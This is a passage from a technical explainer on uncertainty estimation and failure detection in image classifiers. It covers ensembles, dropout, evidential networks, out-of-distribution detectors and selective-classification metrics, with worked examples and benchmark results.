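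The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 on house numbers carries some information, commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A user may care more about the miss rate, which was 78 per cent. This is the share of out-of-distribution images that get through when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones, and the literature calls it FPR95.

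Hein and colleagues then filled half of every training batch with noise and trained the network to give all ten labels equal probability on it. The network's confidence fell to 0.10 on noise, the lowest possible value with ten labels, and to 0.33 on house numbers. The error rate on CIFAR-10 did not change. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those in CIFAR-10, the average confidence only fell from 0.764 to 0.761.

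### Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

Two networks can fit the same training images equally well and still make different predictions for an apple if none of those images showed one, because training didn't determine how to classify it. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles use this kind of disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero during training, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off afterwards, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, average the probabilities and measure how much the runs differ. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) used a dropout probability of 0.25 and 20 runs per image. The method needs no extra training, but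 with 20 complete runs each prediction takes about 20 times as much computation.

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same network design several times from different random starting weights, run the image through every network and average the results. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used five networks, which took five times the training and storage of a single network, and five times the computation per image. On photographs of faces that ten people had each labelled by emotion, a single eight-layer CNN was right 74.8 per cent of the time, Monte Carlo dropout 76.7 per cent and the ensemble 77.8 per cent. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also judged ensembles the best overall at separating the two kinds of uncertainty. A third method, Flipout, which draws random weights, gave no epistemic uncertainty on the ambiguous faces they examined. They regard this as an anomaly, but it shows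 that adding randomness to a network does not guarantee useful disagreement between its predictions.

Many CNNs have no dropout layers. *Building Trust in Deep Learning System towards Automated Disease Detection* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) estimates uncertainty without them, in a ResNet that screens photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. Batch normalisation relies on statistics from a small batch of training images, so the method draws those statistics at random for each run. It runs each photograph 12 times, three times at each of four rotations. The network had learned from patients in Singapore, mostly of Chinese, Malay and Indian ethnicity, and it was more uncertain about a public collection of mainly Caucasian patients. On that collection, averaging the random runs gave a slightly better Brier score than the ordinary network (0.104 against 0.110). On newer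 images from Singapore, the score was slightly worse (0.0113 against 0.0104). The gain is small, but this is a more realistic test than house numbers, because the network could still classify many of the unfamiliar images correctly.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

To get a single number out of several predictions, researchers usually start with entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

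Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and one bit when two labels have half each. The sparrow photograph, with probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, has an entropy of 0.76 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three labels.

Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that member $m$ of an ensemble gives label $k$, and let $\bar p_k$ be the average over all $M$ members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average. Writing out the average in front of the logarithm gives

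$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk}\log_2 \bar p_k$$

Since $\log_2 \bar p_k = \log_2 p_{mk} - \log_2 (p_{mk}/\bar p_k)$, the total splits in two:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\log_2\frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies, also called the expected entropy. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, the same quantity that Elton proposed for comparing a diagnosis with its explanation. The epistemic part is never negative and is zero only when all members give identical probabilities. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much uncertainty about the label would fall if the model's parameters were known. With Monte Carlo dropout, the runs take the place of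 the members.

Some ensembles of two, choosing between sparrow and finch, show how the split works:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, both members give the same ambiguous prediction, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. In the next row, each member predicts a different bird with full confidence, so the uncertainty is all epistemic. The averaged confidence is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. The bottom row shows the main weakness of the approach. If the picture is an apple and both members predict a sparrow with full confidence, there is no disagreement to measure.

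*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty standard for choosing which images to label next, deciding when to abstain and detecting out-of-distribution images. But Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found several incoherencies in the measures of both kinds of uncertainty and questioned whether the two should add up to a total.

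*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several faults of mutual information, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. Suppose complete ignorance means that every probability of "sparrow" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A huge ensemble spread evenly over that range has a total entropy of 1 bit and an expected entropy of 0.72 bits, so its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. An ensemble of two members that are certain of opposite answers has 1 bit of mutual information, more than three times as much as the ensemble that represents complete ignorance.

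### The two parts rise and fall together

Whatever its theoretical faults, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would still be useful if the two numbers measured different things in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* with 19 methods, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and another CNN for CIFAR-10. For each of the 12 methods that allow the split, they ranked the ImageNet test images by aleatoric uncertainty and again by epistemic uncertainty. Images that ranked high on one usually ranked high on the other, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

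Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the network has learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues, using a related way of splitting the uncertainty, estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest to the formulas. But they trained all the networks on full datasets, which may leave little epistemic uncertainty, and the split could work better when training images are scarce.

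Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the estimates with outside evidence. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used disagreement between people who labelled the same ImageNet pictures, and almost all methods' estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether each method could distinguish clean images from moderately damaged ones. The best method was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures an image's distance from the training data. However, it was the only method trained on damage of exactly that severity, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level. For ensembles and similar methods, the measure of disagreement that the theory recommends was often not the best score.

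No method was best at everything. The Mahalanobis score was nearly unrelated to human disagreement, so it was useless for finding ambiguous images but useful alongside a score that could find them. Its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty estimate was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider combining two such scores more promising than splitting one estimate in two.

The aleatoric estimate may also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained small networks on a wavy curve with noise that grows from left to right, then tested them beyond the right-hand end of the data. The true noise kept growing, but the ensemble's estimate of it stayed flat. The test used numbers instead of images, but the problem is general, because a network learns to estimate noise from its training data and can be wrong wherever it has seen none.

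### Evidential networks

Evidential networks try to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network and one run. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the network does not output probabilities directly. It gives each label $k$ an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The sum of the parameters, $S$, is the Dirichlet strength. With $K$ labels, three quantities follow:

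$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The predicted probability of label $k$ is $p_k$, and $b_k$ is the evidence-based belief in that label. The vacuity, $u$, measures lack of evidence, and the beliefs and the vacuity add up to one. Dissonance measures conflict between beliefs. With two labels, it equals twice the smaller belief, so it is zero when all the evidence favours one label and close to one when strong evidence is evenly divided.

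*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the difference with three sets of parameters, which could come from the classifier for sparrows, finches and wrens:

| Situation | $\alpha$ | Probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for a sparrow | 50, 1, 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Strong evidence for all three birds | 50, 50, 50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
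| No evidence for any bird | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities and entropy. High dissonance suggests a bird that resembles all three species, while high vacuity suggests an unfamiliar object, such as an apple.

Developers have to train the network with a special loss. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines the evidence for a label as its logit after ReLU. Its loss rewards probability on the true label, and a penalty pushes the evidence towards zero on images that the network misclassifies. Prediction then takes no more computation than with an ordinary CNN. However, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the gradients vanish during training where the network has no evidence, so it cannot learn from the images on which it most needs training. The paper proposes a modified method to avoid this. The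 two evidential methods were also less accurate than the others in the tests by Mucsányi and colleagues.

A more basic objection concerns what vacuity measures. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that several losses that looked different all train the network towards the same fixed target. For an image whose true label probabilities are $\eta_k$, the best possible parameters are

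$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting that the developer chooses before training. The number of training images does not appear in the formula. With three labels and $\lambda = 0.01$, the total evidence for any familiar image should be 100 and the vacuity 3/103, or 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the evidence should be 10 and the vacuity 0.23. A thousand training images and a million lead to the same values. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as a model learns more, so Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks do not measure it. (The 2018 loss also has a fixed target, though not one with such a simple formula.) When they trained networks on more and more images, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

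Evidential networks still often detect unfamiliar images well. Shen and colleagues argue that they work as simple detectors because training raises total evidence on familiar images, while it tends to stay lower on others. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a smaller $\lambda$, which trains the network to produce more evidence, gave better detection. High vacuity can therefore be a useful warning, even though its value does not measure how much the network has yet to learn.

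Their remedy is to train several networks on random subsets of the data and then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the networks' predictions. The method ranked at or near the top in their comparisons, and its epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data. Prediction still takes little compute, but the developer has to train the other networks first.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) makes a related criticism. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, accepts the criticism but defends the method as a useful heuristic. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) goes further. It derives a new loss from probability theory, replacing terms that earlier versions added by rule of thumb, and proves a bound on the network's error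 on new data. This does not resolve the criticism, because Shen and colleagues already showed that an earlier loss with a similar derivation leads to the fixed target. Showing that the new network's uncertainty falls as its training set grows would answer the criticism more directly.

### Measuring distance and energy

Other detectors leave the trained classifier alone. The Mahalanobis detector works with the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits:

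1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new image with features $h$, compute the distance to the nearest class average:

$$d = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

4. Flag the image if $d$ exceeds a threshold, for example one that 95 per cent of familiar images stay below.

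The matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images hardly vary. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 16 and 1, an image 4 units from the nearest average along the first feature has a distance of $4^2/16 = 1$, while an image 4 units away along the second has a distance of 16. The method requires one run through the training set and a short calculation for each new image. A variant called KNN, for $k$ nearest neighbours, compares the image with the stored features of individual training images, which takes more memory.

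The energy score is cheaper still because it needs only the logits:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Lower energy counts as more familiar. The bird classifier's logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an energy of −4.17, while logits of 14, 12 and 11 give −14.17. Softmax turns both into the same confidence of 0.84, so energy keeps information that softmax discards. But the argument of Hein and colleagues applies to energy too. If the leading logit rises without limit along a line away from the data, the energy falls without limit, and the input is scored as more and more familiar.

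### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot solve the problem. Confidence and energy measure whether the network is unsure which of its labels to choose, while distance measures whether the image's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image came from outside the training distribution.

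In one experiment, a CNN was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then given dogs. A network doesn't need the features that separate cats from dogs to tell a cat from a truck, and this one had not learned them. Its features for cats and dogs largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Scores based on logits can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and the reverse. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that these scores could hardly separate such photographs from images of unknown classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Networks were also about as confident on a set of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, the scores missed on average more than 60 per cent of the out-of-distribution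 images.

To estimate how much a better detector could help, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and out-of-distribution images, though no real detector could have the latter in advance. They treat this classifier's remaining error as unavoidable for any detector that uses the same features. The error was more than 5 per cent on the hardest set even for the largest network they tested, a transformer trained on images from across the internet. They also found that keeping only the most relevant features improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the relevant features were different for each kind of unfamiliar image, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing which kind will appear.

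Training on examples of unfamiliar images helps only if they resemble the ones that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a CNN to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of other pictures. It improved detection on most of their test sets, but accuracy on altered versions of the familiar classes fell by more than 10 per cent. For a developer who wants a classifier to cope with a new scanner, that loss of accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

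Their case against ensembles is less convincing. They argue that unlimited training data would eliminate epistemic uncertainty but not unfamiliar images. In an experiment that varied only a network's last layer, detection of unfamiliar images did get worse as the data grew. However, Shen and colleagues assume that separately trained networks could agree on familiar images and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, which would make detection easier with more data. The experiment does not rule this out, because its models shared the same features and differed only in how they combined them.

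A detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly whether an image lies outside what the network has learned, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though burnt toast can set it off. But the argument of Li and colleagues means that a good result on one kind of unfamiliar image is weak evidence that the detector will work on another.

### Results from 2026

The latest benchmarks fit this picture. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares detectors on networks trained on ImageNet, using five sets of out-of-distribution images. These are some of its figures for one network:

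| Detector | SSB-hard: AUROC | SSB-hard: miss rate | iNaturalist: AUROC | iNaturalist: miss rate | Average miss rate, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.769 | 75% | 0.940 | 27% | 52% |
| Energy | 0.770 | 71% | 0.974 | 13% | 42% |
| KNN | 0.751 | 81% | 0.963 | 18% | 46% |
| GEN | 0.806 | 69% | 0.975 | 12% | 39% |
| ViM | 0.765 | 73% | 0.993 | 3% | 36% |

GEN uses a modified form of entropy, and ViM combines features with logits. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, ViM misses 3 per cent of the images, compared with 27 per cent for plain confidence. On SSB-hard, whose classes are close to those of ImageNet, ViM misses 73 per cent, only slightly fewer than plain confidence. The choice of test images affects the miss rate more than the choice of detector does.

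Rankings of detectors also change from one benchmark to another. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) tested networks trained on CIFAR-100 with similar photographs from two other collections. The average AUROC was 0.803 for plain confidence and 0.809 for energy, but only 0.587 for the Mahalanobis detector, which had performed best on damaged images in the test by Mucsányi and colleagues. Damage changes how an image looks, whereas these photographs differ from the training images mainly in what they show, and the detector was not tuned for that.

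Changing the training loss has not consistently improved detection either. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026), a ranking-based loss was slightly better than the standard one at detecting images very different from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.923 against 0.910, but it did worse on CIFAR-100, with 0.777 against 0.805.

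Outlier exposure gives the most uneven results. *AOE* (2026) reports that a network trained this way on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.999 on photographs from TinyImageNet but 0.767 on photographs from CIFAR-10. The second score is lower than plain confidence achieved in the *Bounding Box* tests. The exposure images in such benchmarks often come from a collection closely related to TinyImageNet, which probably explains the near-perfect score.

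A detector can also score well by picking up differences between image collections, such as sharpness or framing, that are unrelated to what the pictures show. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its out-of-distribution images from ImageNet's own validation set, which should remove much of that advantage.

The practical effect of these miss rates depends on how common unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images are. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and that the threshold accepts 95 per cent of the rest. The detector then flags about 48 familiar images by mistake. At ViM's average miss rate it also flags 32 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, so most of its warnings are false alarms. If the unfamiliar images are as close to the known classes as those in SSB-hard, it flags only 13 of them.

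## Which score best picks out the answers that are wrong?

Most of the images a classifier receives in use should resemble its training images, and it will still label some of them wrongly, as Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker point out in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022). If the network calls a finch a sparrow, a detector of unfamiliar images may not flag the mistake, because the training set contained plenty of finches. To catch such mistakes, developers need a score that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers have proposed many such scores, but few have consistently done better than plain confidence.

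### Answering only above a threshold

In selective classification, the classifier answers when a score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The score can be the confidence or any other number that tends to be higher for right answers. Raising the threshold lowers the answered share, which is the share of images that get an answer (the literature calls it coverage). The selective risk at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of answered images with a wrong label:

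$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i \,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

Here $g(x_i)$ is the score of image $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, and we rank them from the highest score to the lowest. The labels at ranks 4, 8 and 10 are wrong. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these results:

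| Images answered | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 25% | 20% | 14% | 25% | 30% |

Plotting the risk against the share of images answered gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve doesn't rise steadily, because each right answer after an error lowers the risk. A perfect score would rank the three errors 8th, 9th and 10th, so the classifier could answer seven images without a mistake. The score only changes the order of the images, so the risk is always 30 per cent when the classifier has to answer all ten.

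### From the curve to a single number

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers average the selective risk over all possible shares of images answered. The result is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. In the example, the AURC is 0.153. Even a perfect ranking of the seven right and three wrong answers would have an AURC of 0.065. The excess AURC subtracts this minimum, which leaves 0.088.

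*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives far too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. If the only error is at rank 1, the selective risk is 100 per cent when the classifier answers one image, 50 per cent when it answers two, and so on. In a test set of 1,000 images, moving an error from rank 1 to rank 10 cuts its contribution to AURC by 38 per cent, although this hardly changes the ranking.

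Their alternative divides the number of wrong answers by all $N$ images instead of only the answered ones:

$$\text{generalised risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i \,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

Selective risk applies to a patient who already knows that the system answered her case. Generalised risk applies before the system decides whether to answer, and is the chance that an image gets a wrong label and passes the threshold. The AUGRC is the average of the generalised risk over all shares of images answered. An error at rank $t$ adds $(N-t+1)/N^2$ to it, so an error's weight falls by $1/N^2$ with each rank.

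Three classifiers, each tested on ten images, show how the measures can disagree. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.11 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

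The classifier in the bottom row is less accurate than the one above it and also ranks its answers worse, yet it has the better AURC. AUGRC puts the two in the sensible order. It also has a plain meaning: a value of 0.11 says that, averaged over thresholds, 11 of every 100 images get a wrong answer that nobody stops. For a large test set with accuracy $a$, Traub and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

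The second term is what remains with a perfect ranking. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers the total.

The difference matters on real images too. On CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking. The more accurate method made 446 errors, but a handful of very confident ones were enough to give it the worse AURC. Traub and colleagues found ambiguous and mislabelled pictures among the most confident errors of both methods, so AURC was partly penalising the classifiers for labelling mistakes in the dataset. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six datasets tested.

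A hospital that plans to use only the tenth of a classifier's answers with the highest confidence has reason to care most about errors among those answers. For such uses, Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only the relevant part of the curve.

### Calibration and ranking are separate

The classifier that answered "sparrow, 0.8" for every photograph from the garden feeder was perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC was only 0.5, because any threshold would either accept all its answers or reject them all.

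Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the opposite case. Their first model was calibrated, with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second made the same predictions, but a formula squeezed each confidence $c$ into the range from 0.9 to 1:

$$c' = 0.9 + 0.1\,c$$

Half of the answers were right, but the second model's average confidence was 0.95. Its expected calibration error was 0.45, against 0.02 for the first model. Both models had an AUROC of 0.82 because squeezing the scores did not change their order. The second model's scores would mislead anyone who read them as probabilities, but with a suitable threshold they would flag the same errors as the first model's.

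Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling doesn't affect the detection of errors. This is strictly true only with two labels. For example, an image with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.88, and one with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, so the second ranks higher. A temperature of 2 changes these confidences to 0.73 and 0.69, so the first ranks higher. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can therefore change which answers pass a confidence threshold.

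### Two rivals to plain confidence

The Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares a new image's features with those of the training images. As Bernhardt and colleagues describe it, the score is a ratio of two distances:

$$\text{Trust Score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest image of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest image of the predicted class}}$$

If the network answers "sparrow", and the nearest sparrow is 2 units away and the nearest finch or wren is 6 units away, the Trust Score is 6/2 = 3. If the nearest sparrow is 4 units away and a finch is 2 units away, the score is 2/4 = 0.5, and the answer looks doubtful even if the softmax confidence is high. The method needs no retraining, but the developer has to keep the training features and search them for each new image.

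ConfidNet, proposed by Corbière and colleagues in 2019, is a small additional network that learns to predict whether the classifier is right. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a finch 0.84 for "sparrow" and 0.11 for "finch". Its confidence is 0.84. The 0.11 it gives the true label would be a far better warning, but nobody knows the true label when the classifier is in use. The label is known during training, so ConfidNet learns then to estimate the true label's probability from the classifier's features. It probably has few errors to learn from, because a large CNN makes few mistakes on its own training images.

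Other methods change the classifier's training or use its outputs differently. DeepGamblers trains the classifier to produce an extra score for declining to answer. DOCTOR uses the sum of the squared probabilities, which covers all the labels instead of only the top one. Monte Carlo dropout can also give a score by averaging the confidence over its runs.

### Plain confidence was hard to beat

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that four research fields were working on the same problem with different tests. The fields were detecting misclassified images, detecting unfamiliar images, estimating uncertainty, and selective classification. Methods from different fields had seldom been compared. For example, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers had never been tested against each other, despite their similar aims.

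Jaeger and colleagues put them through one benchmark, with classifiers trained on six datasets that included wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. The tests used ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, new varieties of known classes, and wholly new classes. The CNNs ranged from a small network to a ResNet-50, and the dropout methods used 50 runs per image. These are some of the AURC values for CNNs, multiplied by 1,000:

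| Test images | Confidence | Confidence averaged over dropout runs | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
| Wildlife, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 |
| Tissue | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Tissue, shifted | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

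No method from the literature beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet and DeepGamblers did well on familiar tissue images but badly on wildlife, and DeepGamblers was much worse than plain confidence when the tissue images changed. Detectors designed for unfamiliar images did best only on new classes, mostly those that looked nothing like the training set, and did worse than confidence when known classes changed in appearance.

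Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat dropout averaging on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet had the higher AUROC, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate, enough to give dropout the lower (better) AURC. A method can even raise its AUROC by making the classifier less accurate, if the additional errors are easy to detect.

Bernhardt and colleagues chose the opposite design. They wanted to measure the ranking alone, so they avoided AURC and, where possible, used the same classifier for every score. They tested nine scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The main tests used a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, trained five times from different starting points. None of the scores consistently beat plain confidence. They reached the same conclusion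 when they repeated most of the comparison with two other CNN designs.

Ensembles show why the choice of measure matters. In the medical tests, averaging three networks raised accuracy from 66.3 to 68.2 per cent on kidney cells and from 83.8 to 85.3 per cent on colon tissue, but did not consistently improve the ranking of right and wrong answers. An ensemble is still worth using, mainly because it makes fewer errors and so leaves fewer that could go undetected.

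The Trust Score did well on some of the medical datasets but clearly worse than confidence on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in the network's features. The overlap may explain the poor results, because the score compares an image's distances to the nearest examples of different classes, and those distances are about equal when the classes are mixed together. Six datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, but a developer can check how well the classes separate before choosing the Trust Score.

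The two benchmarks led to the same conclusion with different measures, which makes it more convincing. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the faults of AURC. When Traub and colleagues rescored the first benchmark with AUGRC, no method consistently beat plain confidence, though dropout averaging improved it in most settings. Softmax confidence is therefore the sensible starting point for a new CNN, with dropout averaging or an ensemble added if there is enough computing power. A more elaborate score is worth using only if it beats softmax confidence on the developer's own images.

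The numerical precision of the softmax calculation also matters. If two images have gaps of 20 and 30 between their top logit and the next, their confidences differ only after the eighth decimal place, so a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores both as exactly 1 and loses their order. Jaeger and colleagues found that this did little harm in CNNs at 32 bits, but at 16 bits the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.937 to 0.920. Even 32 bits were too few for a vision transformer, whose AUROC was 0.859 compared with 0.949 at 64 bits. They recommend using 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. Some published improvements over plain confidence, at least on transformers, may be partly due to rounding.

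### Adding a neighbour distance to confidence

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) keeps confidence and adds a second score. Its starting point is that confidence is a single number calculated from many features, 2,048 in a ResNet-50. For any given image, confidence rises fastest along one direction in feature space. A small step at right angles to that direction leaves confidence almost unchanged, like a step along a contour line on a hillside, and a ResNet-50 has 2,047 independent directions in which to take such a step. Two images can therefore get the same confidence even if one has features unlike those of any sparrow in the training set.

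This argument shows only that confidence may leave out something useful. Any single score, including the one Shin and Kim propose, has just as many flat directions. They therefore ran experiments to find which of the ignored information helps detect errors. Much of what feature distances measure turned out to be redundant with confidence. On a vision transformer, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. An unusual pattern in the features that vary least among the training images still helped.

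Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep the features of those it labels correctly. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. What is left of each feature vector is its residual.
2. Compute the residual of a new image. Measure its distance to the 100th nearest residual among the training images of the predicted class.
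3. Turn the distance into a number $s_r$, the share of correctly labelled validation images that have a larger distance. Convert the confidence in the same way into $s_m$, the share that have a lower confidence.
4. Combine the two with a weight $w$, chosen on ordinary validation images:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.8. One photograph has fairly high confidence, with $s_m = 0.6$, but its residual is very unusual for a sparrow, with $s_r = 0.02$. Its combined score is −1.19. A second photograph has lower confidence, with $s_m = 0.4$, and an ordinary residual, with $s_r = 0.5$. Its score is higher, at −0.87, so CANARY ranks its answer as safer.

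Shin and Kim tested five networks, three of them CNNs, on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet each. In 382 of the 385 comparisons, CANARY's excess AURC was at least as good as that of plain confidence. By AUROC it was at least as good in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The average AUROC for the CNNs was:

| CNN | Confidence, ordinary images | Confidence, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images |
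|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.832 | 0.841 |

The gain from adding CANARY was largest where confidence did worst at ranking ordinary images, and Shin and Kim found the same tendency across nine networks. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation images to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding. The largest gain for a CNN was on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, where EfficientNet's AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

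The figure of 382 out of 385 is weaker evidence than it seems, because 375 of the comparisons use ImageNet pictures with different kinds and degrees of artificial damage, so the results are far from independent. The improvements are also small. EfficientNet's AUGRC fell from 0.1553 to 0.1533, which means two fewer undetected wrong answers per 1,000 images, averaged over thresholds, and ConvNeXt had one fewer.

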